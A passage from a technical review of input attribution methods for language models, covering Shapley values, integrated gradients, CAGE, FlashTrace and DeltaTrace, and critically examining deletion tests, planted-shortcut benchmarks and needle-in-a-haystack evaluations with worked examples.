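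The proof for the sliding window contains a mistake, but its conclusion is right. Naudot and colleagues use four parts, $a$ to $d$, with a value of 1 for $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, 2 for all four parts, and 0 for every other coalition. With windows of two parts, they report scores of ½, ½, ¼ and 0. They calculated these scores without the parts outside the window, although their algorithm keeps those parts in place. With those parts included, the scores are 1, 1, ¾ and ½, which sum to 3¼ instead of 2, and $a$ and $c$ still get different scores despite having equal effects.

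Storing one answer per coalition restores completeness because every term uses the same value. However, the scores then describe one set of random answers, and Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging $k$ new answers each time reduces the typical remainder by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ but doesn't eliminate it. If an analyst instead averages several answers for each coalition and stores the average, the scores add up exactly and are less noisy. With 10 parts and 10 answers per coalition, this takes 10,240 answers.

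In the diagnosis experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly random answers. The value of a coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the model's answer to that coalition and its answer to the full list. Shapley values computed from stored answers agreed most consistently with those computed from new answers, while agreement for leave-one-out varied noticeably with the number of symptoms. The scores from new answers were the reference, but they were also random, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the reference.

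Using the log-probability of a fixed answer avoids this problem, because the model doesn't generate any new text after the original answer. The attribution scores still explain only that answer, and a second answer to the same prompt might depend on other parts of the prompt.

### Generated tokens are outputs and inputs

Generated tokens become input for later ones, so two items in Nguyen's Attribution Contract matter especially for long answers: which text the analyst holds fixed and which tokens can receive a score.

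Suppose a model summarises a report and includes a date that isn't in it. An analyst scores all the text before the date, and most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary. The report may still have contributed to the error, because the scores show which tokens helped predict the next one, given everything already written. Nguyen calls concluding that the report played no part the self-attribution fallacy. To find out which passage of the report contributed to the date, the analyst has to hold the summary fixed and score only the report. This could reveal a misleading passage in the source, while scoring all the text could reveal a problem in how the model continues its own writing.

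With integrated gradients (IG), an analyst can hold a token fixed by using its actual embedding in the baseline, so that it receives no score. Nguyen did this for the generated tokens in OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 questions. The resulting ranking of prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the ranking when generated tokens could receive scores, and on average just over half of the top five tokens were the same. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its logit changed the ranking by a similar amount, with a correlation of 0.57. These figures come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens.

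The analyst may also have to hold parts of the model's computation fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The router's choice can change suddenly along IG's path, and gradients don't capture the resulting jump in the output. Nguyen measured, on 60 questions, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. With 200 steps, the median gap was 47% when the router's choices could change along the path, but 17% when they were fixed to those made for the actual input.

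Holding the generated text fixed leaves out whatever the prompt contributed through that text. In the translation "Le chien est noir", the prompt word "dog" influences "chien", which in turn helps predict "noir". Explaining only "noir", with "Le chien est" held fixed, misses this indirect influence. Explaining the log-probability of the whole sentence includes the influence of "dog" on "chien", but no longer isolates the reasons for "noir".

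### Long reasoning absorbs the credit

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 apples. How many apples does she have?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "She has 12 apples." The model can copy "12" from its reasoning, so an attribution method may give almost no direct credit to the first sentence of the prompt, even though that sentence contains both numbers.

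*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem in which Qwen3 8B has to follow values through a chain of variables. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of the relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. This is a single example, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how large it usually is.

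Long outputs also increase the computation. Most attribution methods score the $N$ context tokens for one output token at a time, so repeating this for $M$ output tokens takes work proportional to $M \times N$. Pramanik and colleagues extend HETA to longer outputs in this way and report that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens. According to Pan and colleagues, explaining a 5,000-token output with IG can take more than 10 hours.

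IG doesn't require this repetition if the analyst wants only one set of scores for the whole output. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so applying IG to the total log-probability gives the same signed scores as adding up the results for each token. But these combined scores don't show which parts of the prompt led to which reasoning steps, and an analyst needs that information to trace an answer back through those steps.

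### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace credit through the generated text with a method called CAGE. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score all the earlier sentences, including generated ones. It then replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 for each generated sentence. These scores become the weights in a graph that links each generated sentence to earlier ones.

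For the apple problem, the weights might be:

| Sentence explained | Statement in the prompt | Question in the prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Earlier methods would discard the 0.6 and keep only the direct credit, which is 0.1 for the statement and 0.3 for the question. CAGE divides the 0.6 between them in the proportions of the first row, so the statement gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the question gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

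With more steps of reasoning, the method adds up the products of the weights along every path from the answer to the prompt. If the matrix $A$ holds the weights, the totals are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many terms because links only go backwards in the text. You can think of the sum as a random walk that starts at the answer, moves to earlier sentences with probabilities given by the weights, and stops when it reaches the prompt. A prompt sentence's score is the probability that the walk ends there, so the prompt sentences' scores for each explained sentence sum to 1.

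Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They used MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, and Facts, in which the model lists some of the facts in its prompt. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. On two versions of this test, CAGE outperformed the same method without the graph in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On arithmetic problems, where they also tested two smaller models, CAGE did better in another 40 out of 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

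The size of the gain depends on the underlying method. With Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, the average remaining probability during deletion fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for leave-one-out but only from 0.395 to 0.361 for IG (lower is better). On Facts, one method improved only from 0.185 to 0.184. The 40 comparisons reuse the same models and questions, so they are not independent.

On the arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz also measured how many of the relevant sentences got close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure favours even scores, although one sentence in a problem may matter more than another. The irrelevant sentences were easy to recognise because each read "Unrelated sentence."

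CAGE divides a sentence's credit among its sources in the same proportions, however the later text uses that sentence. If the model writes "Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 5 pears" and the answer uses only the apples, the prompt's sentence about pears still gets some of the credit. CAGE also discards negative scores, so it can't show which sentences made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative scores substantially reduced faithfulness, because the signs kept changing along the paths and cancelled information.

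### Scoring a whole span at once

CAGE needs a separate set of scores for every generated sentence. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, scores a whole span of tokens together. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), which examines the vectors inside the model instead of removing text. At each position, a layer's output is a sum of vectors, some of which attention has brought from earlier tokens. The method measures a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$ by

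$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For $y = (3, -1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, subtracting $z$ reduces the sum from 4 to 2, so $z$ gets a score of 2.

FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the span and scores contributions to the total. The contribution of source token $j$ to position $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$ that doesn't depend on $i$. Its contribution to the span $S$ is therefore

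$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The program adds the attention weights first and handles each $v_j$ only once. For vectors with $D$ coordinates, the work per layer falls from about $M \times N \times D$ to $N \times (M + D)$. The $M \times N$ term remains, but it now involves single numbers instead of vectors with thousands of coordinates.

To trace credit through the reasoning, FlashTrace first scores the answer. It then scores the reasoning as a second span, weighting each token by the credit it received from the answer. If $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the prompt scores from these two rounds and $\rho_0$ is the share of the answer's credit that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

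$$w = w_0 + \rho_0\, w_1$$

Pan and colleagues use only this one extra round, which they call a hop, though more are possible. Some credit can therefore stay in the reasoning. If the reasoning gets 90% of the credit in the first round and keeps 80% of that in the second, only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% reaches the prompt.

For a 5,000-token output and a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while repeating IFR for every output token took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of over 130 times. The advantage is much smaller when the output is short compared with the prompt. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds, but its scores were much less faithful.

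On the variable-tracking task with Qwen3 8B, FlashTrace placed between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in its top 10%, depending on the version of the task. The highest figure for any other method was IFR's 25.3%. Yet when Pan and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting high-scoring tokens, FlashTrace and IFR had similar results, and IFR was slightly better in one version.

The MorehopQA results help separate the effects of the two techniques. The table gives the average probability remaining during deletion, so lower is better.

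| Method | Probability during deletion |
|---|---|
| IFR, scores averaged over answer tokens | 0.146 |
| IFR, traced through every reasoning token | 0.116 |
| FlashTrace, no hop through the reasoning | 0.127 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 |

These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that one hop significantly improves faithfulness. One hop improved a related measure only from 0.209 to 0.205. FlashTrace's advantage over plain IFR on this dataset comes from scoring the answer as a single span. Tracing credit through the reasoning helped IFR when it treated each reasoning token separately, which fits Walker and Ewetz's results. Adding the reasoning tokens together may lose some of the information that makes tracing useful. The token-by-token version is more accurate, and although it took 11.2 seconds per example compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace,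 it is fast enough to use on short reasoning.

The evidence for long prompts is also limited. The main retrieval and tracking tests used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and an additional test went up to 4,096. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace can miss important tokens when the evidence is spread over many of them, and can score formatting and connecting words too highly. They also note that opposing vectors in a span could cancel when added. When an answer depends on many small details, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

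### Later extensions

Other researchers have applied the same idea to different kinds of output. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines direct and indirect contributions in models that reason about images and text. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces credit through multi-turn conversations in which a model uses software tools, and links each tool's result to the request that produced it.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of negative scores in CAGE and FlashTrace. The method holds the whole response fixed and shows which prompt tokens support it and which oppose it. It uses secant slopes (the change in a function's output divided by the change in its input) instead of gradients at the actual input. For the saturating function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the secant slope between 0 and 2 is ½, while the gradient at 2 is zero. DeltaTrace combines these slopes backwards through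 the network.

On a test of finding facts planted in long texts, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace. It also had the best deletion results on most retrieval and reasoning tasks, although this comparison covers only one model with standard attention.

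## How can we tell which attribution is right?

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for a real language model, so most of the results so far come from deletion tests, which remove tokens according to their scores and record how the output changes. But many attribution methods also compute their scores by removing tokens, so a test can favour a method that removes them in the same way.

### Three deletion measures

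Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Let $x_{-k}$ be the text without its highest-scoring $k$ percent of tokens, and $x_{+k}$ the text with only those tokens. The three common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_{+k}), \qquad \text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(x_{-k})}{p(x)}$$

averaged over many texts. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the top tokens and 0.8 with only the top tokens. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 (higher is better), while sufficiency is 0.1 and log-odds is −1.1 (lower is better). Despite its name, log-odds compares probabilities, not odds.

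None of these formulas specifies what replaces the missing tokens, and that choice can determine which method scores best. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and hiding one word changes that probability as follows.

| Hidden word | Probability with padding | Probability with a mask token |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "long" | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out ranks "dull" first when it replaces words with padding, and "long" first when it uses a mask token. If the test hides each method's top word with padding, the model's output falls by 0.5 for "dull" and 0.2 for "long". If the test uses a mask token, the output falls by 0.1 for "dull" and 0.4 for "long". When a test hides a single token, no method can score higher than leave-one-out with the same replacement, because the leave-one-out scores are the results of the test.

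The link also exists for integrated gradients (IG), but it is looser. Sanyal and Ren's experiments with Discretized IG (DIG) used padding both as the replacement in the log-odds test and as the baseline for IG and DIG. This match doesn't explain why DIG usually beat IG, but it could have favoured both over a method with a different baseline. The reversal that Pham and colleagues found for input marginalisation is a clearer case of the same problem.

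*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes the same point about Value Zeroing, a method that sets a token's internal vectors to zero and measures the effect. According to the paper, this method should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that track the prediction's probability. That holds only if the test removes one token at a time, because Value Zeroing, like leave-one-out, can miss repeated information. The paper's test removed 5% of the tokens at each step and recorded how often the predicted label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama-3.1-8B, but the last layer's attention weights did better on Mistral-7B.

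If a test used a replacement that none of the methods uses, no method would have a direct advantage. The altered texts would still be unfamiliar to the model, so Hase and colleagues' objection to out-of-distribution inputs applies to the tests as much as to the methods.

### Tests that reward high scores

Some newer tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. Two of these are Soft-NS, which measures sufficiency, and Soft-NC, which measures comprehensiveness. Both first rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS then keeps each token's embedding with probability equal to its score $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while Soft-NC keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$.

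Both tests then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $d_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ d_0 - d_{\text{keep}})}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Higher values are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. But a method that gives tokens higher scores overall keeps more of the text in Soft-NS and removes more of it in Soft-NC. Either can raise the result, even if the method ranks the tokens badly. *Faithfulness Evaluation* measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

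| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept many words. HETA's large lead on Soft-NC may have the same flaw and partly reflect how much text each method removed.

The paper's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

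$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.36 have an average of 0.5. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ they become 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. The corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, repeat this adjustment for target averages from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

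With the correction, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as they should. But on the comprehensiveness test, π-Soft-NC, random scores still beat two established methods on Llama-3.1-70B, averaging 0.377 against 0.372 for gradient times input and 0.366 for IG. A test that can't reliably separate established methods from random scores is weak evidence for ranking them, although the methods themselves may also be at fault.

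Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models, but its lead on Llama-3.1-8B depends on one dataset, BoolQ. Soft-NC can exceed 1 if a partly erased text changes the output more than a fully erased one. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the values ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while no value on the other four datasets was above 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, while Value Zeroing and attention both average 0.57. Grad-ELLM also fell from first to seventh of nine methods when the test held the model's attention weights at their values for the original text. In addition, the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was set to whatever worked best for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

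### Planting a shortcut

A researcher who controls the training data can design it so that the right attribution is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial examples to three datasets, two of film reviews (SST2 and IMDB) and one of toxic comments. Each added example was an ordinary text with special tokens inserted, and these tokens alone determined its label.

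They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token gives the label. In the second, a token gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order gives the label. For the last two, they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that token alone.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. A faithful method should therefore rank the special tokens highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are special tokens, counting the top one or two depending on the shortcut.

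The models were BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table gives the precision on SST2.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: two tokens | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: two tokens | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
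| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| IG, mask baseline (unknown token for the LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts on the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method that passes the easy one-token test can still fail the harder ones.

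Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, changing IG's baseline from padding to the mask token raised precision from 0.14 to 0.71 on the order shortcut and from 0.28 to 0.99 on IMDB's one-token shortcut, but padding was slightly better on SST2's one-token shortcut. How an analyst turns a gradient vector into one number also matters. Taking the mean of its coordinates instead of a norm lowered BERT's precision on SST2's one-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4.

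With a zero baseline, IG had the same precision as gradient times input on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector before its first layer, so shrinking the vectors towards zero barely changes the output along most of the path.

These results avoid the circularity of deletion tests because judging the scores doesn't require removing anything. But their scope is narrow. Bastings and colleagues used one trained copy of each model per setting, and a model's reliance on a few planted tokens is simpler than most of what it does with text. They also tested small classifiers, so we can't use the results to choose a method for a chat model.

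### One example that settles the rule

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, moved the known answer from the training data to the prompt, and tested decoder-only models. A prompt might contain these examples:

- aa → aaaa
- hh → hhhh
- vvv → vvvvv

The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only the third shows that the rule is to add two. If the model answers a new question correctly, the third example should have a high attribution score.

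They built five tasks of this kind, plus a simple memory task, and used six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on each task and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. They scored each example by summing its tokens' scores, except for erasure, which hid a whole example by masking attention to it.

Erasure generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm did best in most tasks and IG did worst in all six tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, IG did consistently better with a zero baseline than with a padding baseline. The gradient methods tended to get worse as models got larger, while another method, asking the model which example had helped it, got better.

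This comparison put IG at a disadvantage. For the other three methods, Ye and colleagues explained the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the answer under the rival rule. For IG, they explained only the right answer. A fairer test would have used the same quantity for all four methods.

The known answer can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example in a task where the rule was either to copy the letter at a fixed position or to pick the odd one out. Without that example, Gemma-2-2B was right 98% of the time when the first rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the second was. The model defaulted to copying, so it needed the decisive example only in the half of cases where copying was wrong.

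This accounts for much of erasure's apparent failure. Suppose erasure always finds the decisive example when the model's answer depends on it, and otherwise picks one of the ten examples at random. It would then rank the decisive example first in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of questions. The observed figures were 56%, 50% and 50% for the three tasks with the strongest defaults, and 92% for adding or doubling letters, where the default was weaker.

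A low score for an example that the model doesn't need is arguably correct, but the model may still use that example when it is present. Even if we know which example lets a logical reader identify the rule, we can't be sure which one the model used.

### Finding a needle in a haystack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on much longer prompts. Each prompt began with general instructions, followed by a long irrelevant text with a secret message hidden in it: the password to enter "the zone of Hagazin" is "Yin". The prompt ended by asking for the password. If the model answered correctly, they scored every token of the prompt for its influence on that answer and calculated the hit ratio:

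$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the instructions, message and question}}{\text{total score of the whole prompt}}$$

They used LLaMA-2-7B with up to 4,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with up to 10,000. The methods included the gradient norm, gradient times input, TokenSHAP, AtMan, AT2, and TDD, which uses the model's distributions over tokens. They also proposed their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which adjusts how much attention each token receives to make the answer as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps most adjustments small.

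On LLaMA-2-7B, the hit ratio of AT2, the best of the existing methods, fell from 21% at 1,000 tokens to 7% at 4,000. Zhang and colleagues report that over 90% of the total score can fall on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. On Mistral-7B, the existing methods gave irrelevant text 94% to 99% of the score at that length, and ABO gave it 85%. They conclude that common methods can be "actively misleading" on long prompts.

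The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure alone. Suppose that 100 relevant tokens score 1 each and 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.02 each. The totals are 100 and 200, so the hit ratio is 33%, even though every relevant token scores 50 times as high as every irrelevant one. If there were ten times as many irrelevant tokens with the same score each, the hit ratio would be under 5%.

The published figures allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the length of the text. If every token had the same score, the hit ratio would equal the share of tokens that are relevant, $h_0$. For a method with hit ratio $h$, the average relevant token therefore scores

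$$r = \frac{h / (1 - h)}{h_0 / (1 - h_0)}$$

times as much as the average irrelevant token. The table applies this formula to the results for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | $r$, 1,000 tokens | $r$, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
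| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Every method's hit ratio fell sharply, yet every method separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The DeepSeek model shows the same pattern. The results on LLaMA-2-7B are mixed. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, AT2's ratio of relevant to irrelevant scores rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.7, but the ratio for gradient times input fell from 1.7 to 0.9. Gradient times input really did fail at 4,000 tokens, because it scored irrelevant tokens slightly higher on average than relevant ones.

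An average ratio doesn't show whether a method ranks tokens well either, since a few very high scores could produce it. Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking separately by removing the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checking whether the model still answered multiple-choice questions correctly. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B got 80% right using the gradient norm, 81% using AT2 and 82% using ABO, compared with 46% using equal scores. With 90% removed, the figures were 41%, 56%, 65% and 4%, in the same order. So even methods with very low hit ratios produced useful rankings, and ABO's advantage appeared only when few tokens remained.

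The hit ratio still matters to an analyst who adds up scores by passage. At 0.02 per token, an irrelevant document of 3,000 tokens would total 60, twice the total for a relevant sentence of 30 tokens that score 1 each. But the measure also favours methods that give most tokens a score near zero, which ABO's penalty encourages. Subtracting a small constant from every score could raise a method's hit ratio without changing its ranking. Soft-NS has the opposite bias, because it favours methods that give many tokens a high score.

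### Does irrelevant text have no effect?

The needle test also assumes that text irrelevant to a human reader has no influence on the model's answer. The model still processes that text, which could change the probability of "Yin" without preventing the model from giving that answer. Checking that the model answers "Yin" therefore doesn't verify the assumption.

Suppose the probability is 0.99 with only the instructions, message and question, and 0.90 with 10,000 tokens of other text added. The added text lowered the log-probability by about 0.1, so a faithful method should give it a negative total attribution. Long texts can do this by drawing attention away from the message or changing its position. Zhang and colleagues found that position matters. When they hid three contradictory passwords in one prompt, models consistently favoured the first.

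Some of the tokens counted as relevant may matter very little. For example, the instructions include a request for short answers, but the model might reply "Yin" without it. An analyst can check both assumptions by deleting the irrelevant text, then the instructions, and recording the probability of "Yin" each time. The hit ratio should count a group of tokens as irrelevant only if removing it leaves that probability almost unchanged.

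### Rankings on current models

In March 2026, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues published rankings for several current models in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method, LTP, starts from the direction that raises the chosen token's logit and passes it backwards through the network. Their two tests of the method both replace embeddings with zeros. Disruption removes the top-scoring tokens, so a low remaining probability is better. Recovery removes all the other tokens, so a high probability is better.

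The two strategies can disagree. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, it did slightly worse than random scores on disruption (85.3 compared with 84.4, where lower is better) but much better on recovery (92.5 compared with 85.9). Repetition could explain this. If a review states its verdict several times, a method that finds only one of those statements can pass the recovery test but fail the disruption test.

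*Faithfulness Evaluation* used the same model and collection of reviews, so the two papers' results can be compared. Its deletion test measures how often the label changes as the top tokens are removed, and its insertion test measures how often it changes as they are added back. Higher scores are better on every metric except insertion and disruption, where lower is better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC | Disruption | Recovery |
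|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.603 | 0.433 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
| IG | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.585 | 0.410 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.570 | 0.402 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.568 | 0.399 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.551 | 0.412 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

IG did better than random scores on four of the six tests and worse on the other two. The papers' procedures differ in ways that could matter. Jantsch and colleagues used only short reviews, left the rest of the prompt intact and measured probabilities instead of label changes.

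Attention came first on every test except recovery, but the best choice for this model may depend on the dataset. In the same deletion test on BoolQ, attention scored 0.239 and gradient times input scored 0.296. Attention weights also generally did badly on Ye and colleagues' inductive tasks.

Results for the plain gradient also conflict. It was the best gradient method in the inductive tasks, but Jantsch and colleagues found it no better than random scores on questions about passages from SQuAD. Subtracting disruption from recovery gives −3.3 for the gradient, 1.8 for random scores, 29.2 for gradient times input and 61.6 for IG. Bastings and colleagues found that how a gradient vector is converted into one number can determine whether the method works, so differences in that step might explain part of the disagreement.

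Even within one study, the ranking of methods depends on the model. When Jantsch and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test on Qwen3-4B, IG's combined score dropped from 61.6 to 8.6, while that of averaged attention weights rose from 72.4 to 79.9. LTP had the best combined SQuAD score on both models, with 74.8 and 81.9, but averaged attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, and another method beat it on short factual statements with Qwen3-4B.

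Grad-ELLM, ABO and LTP each score best on a measure that its own developers chose or designed. Independent tests that compare all three on the same models and tasks would be more informative than any of these rankings. Until such tests exist, an analyst can plant a known answer in prompts similar to the ones that need explaining, remove it to confirm that the model relies on it, and compare each method with random scores on the same model.
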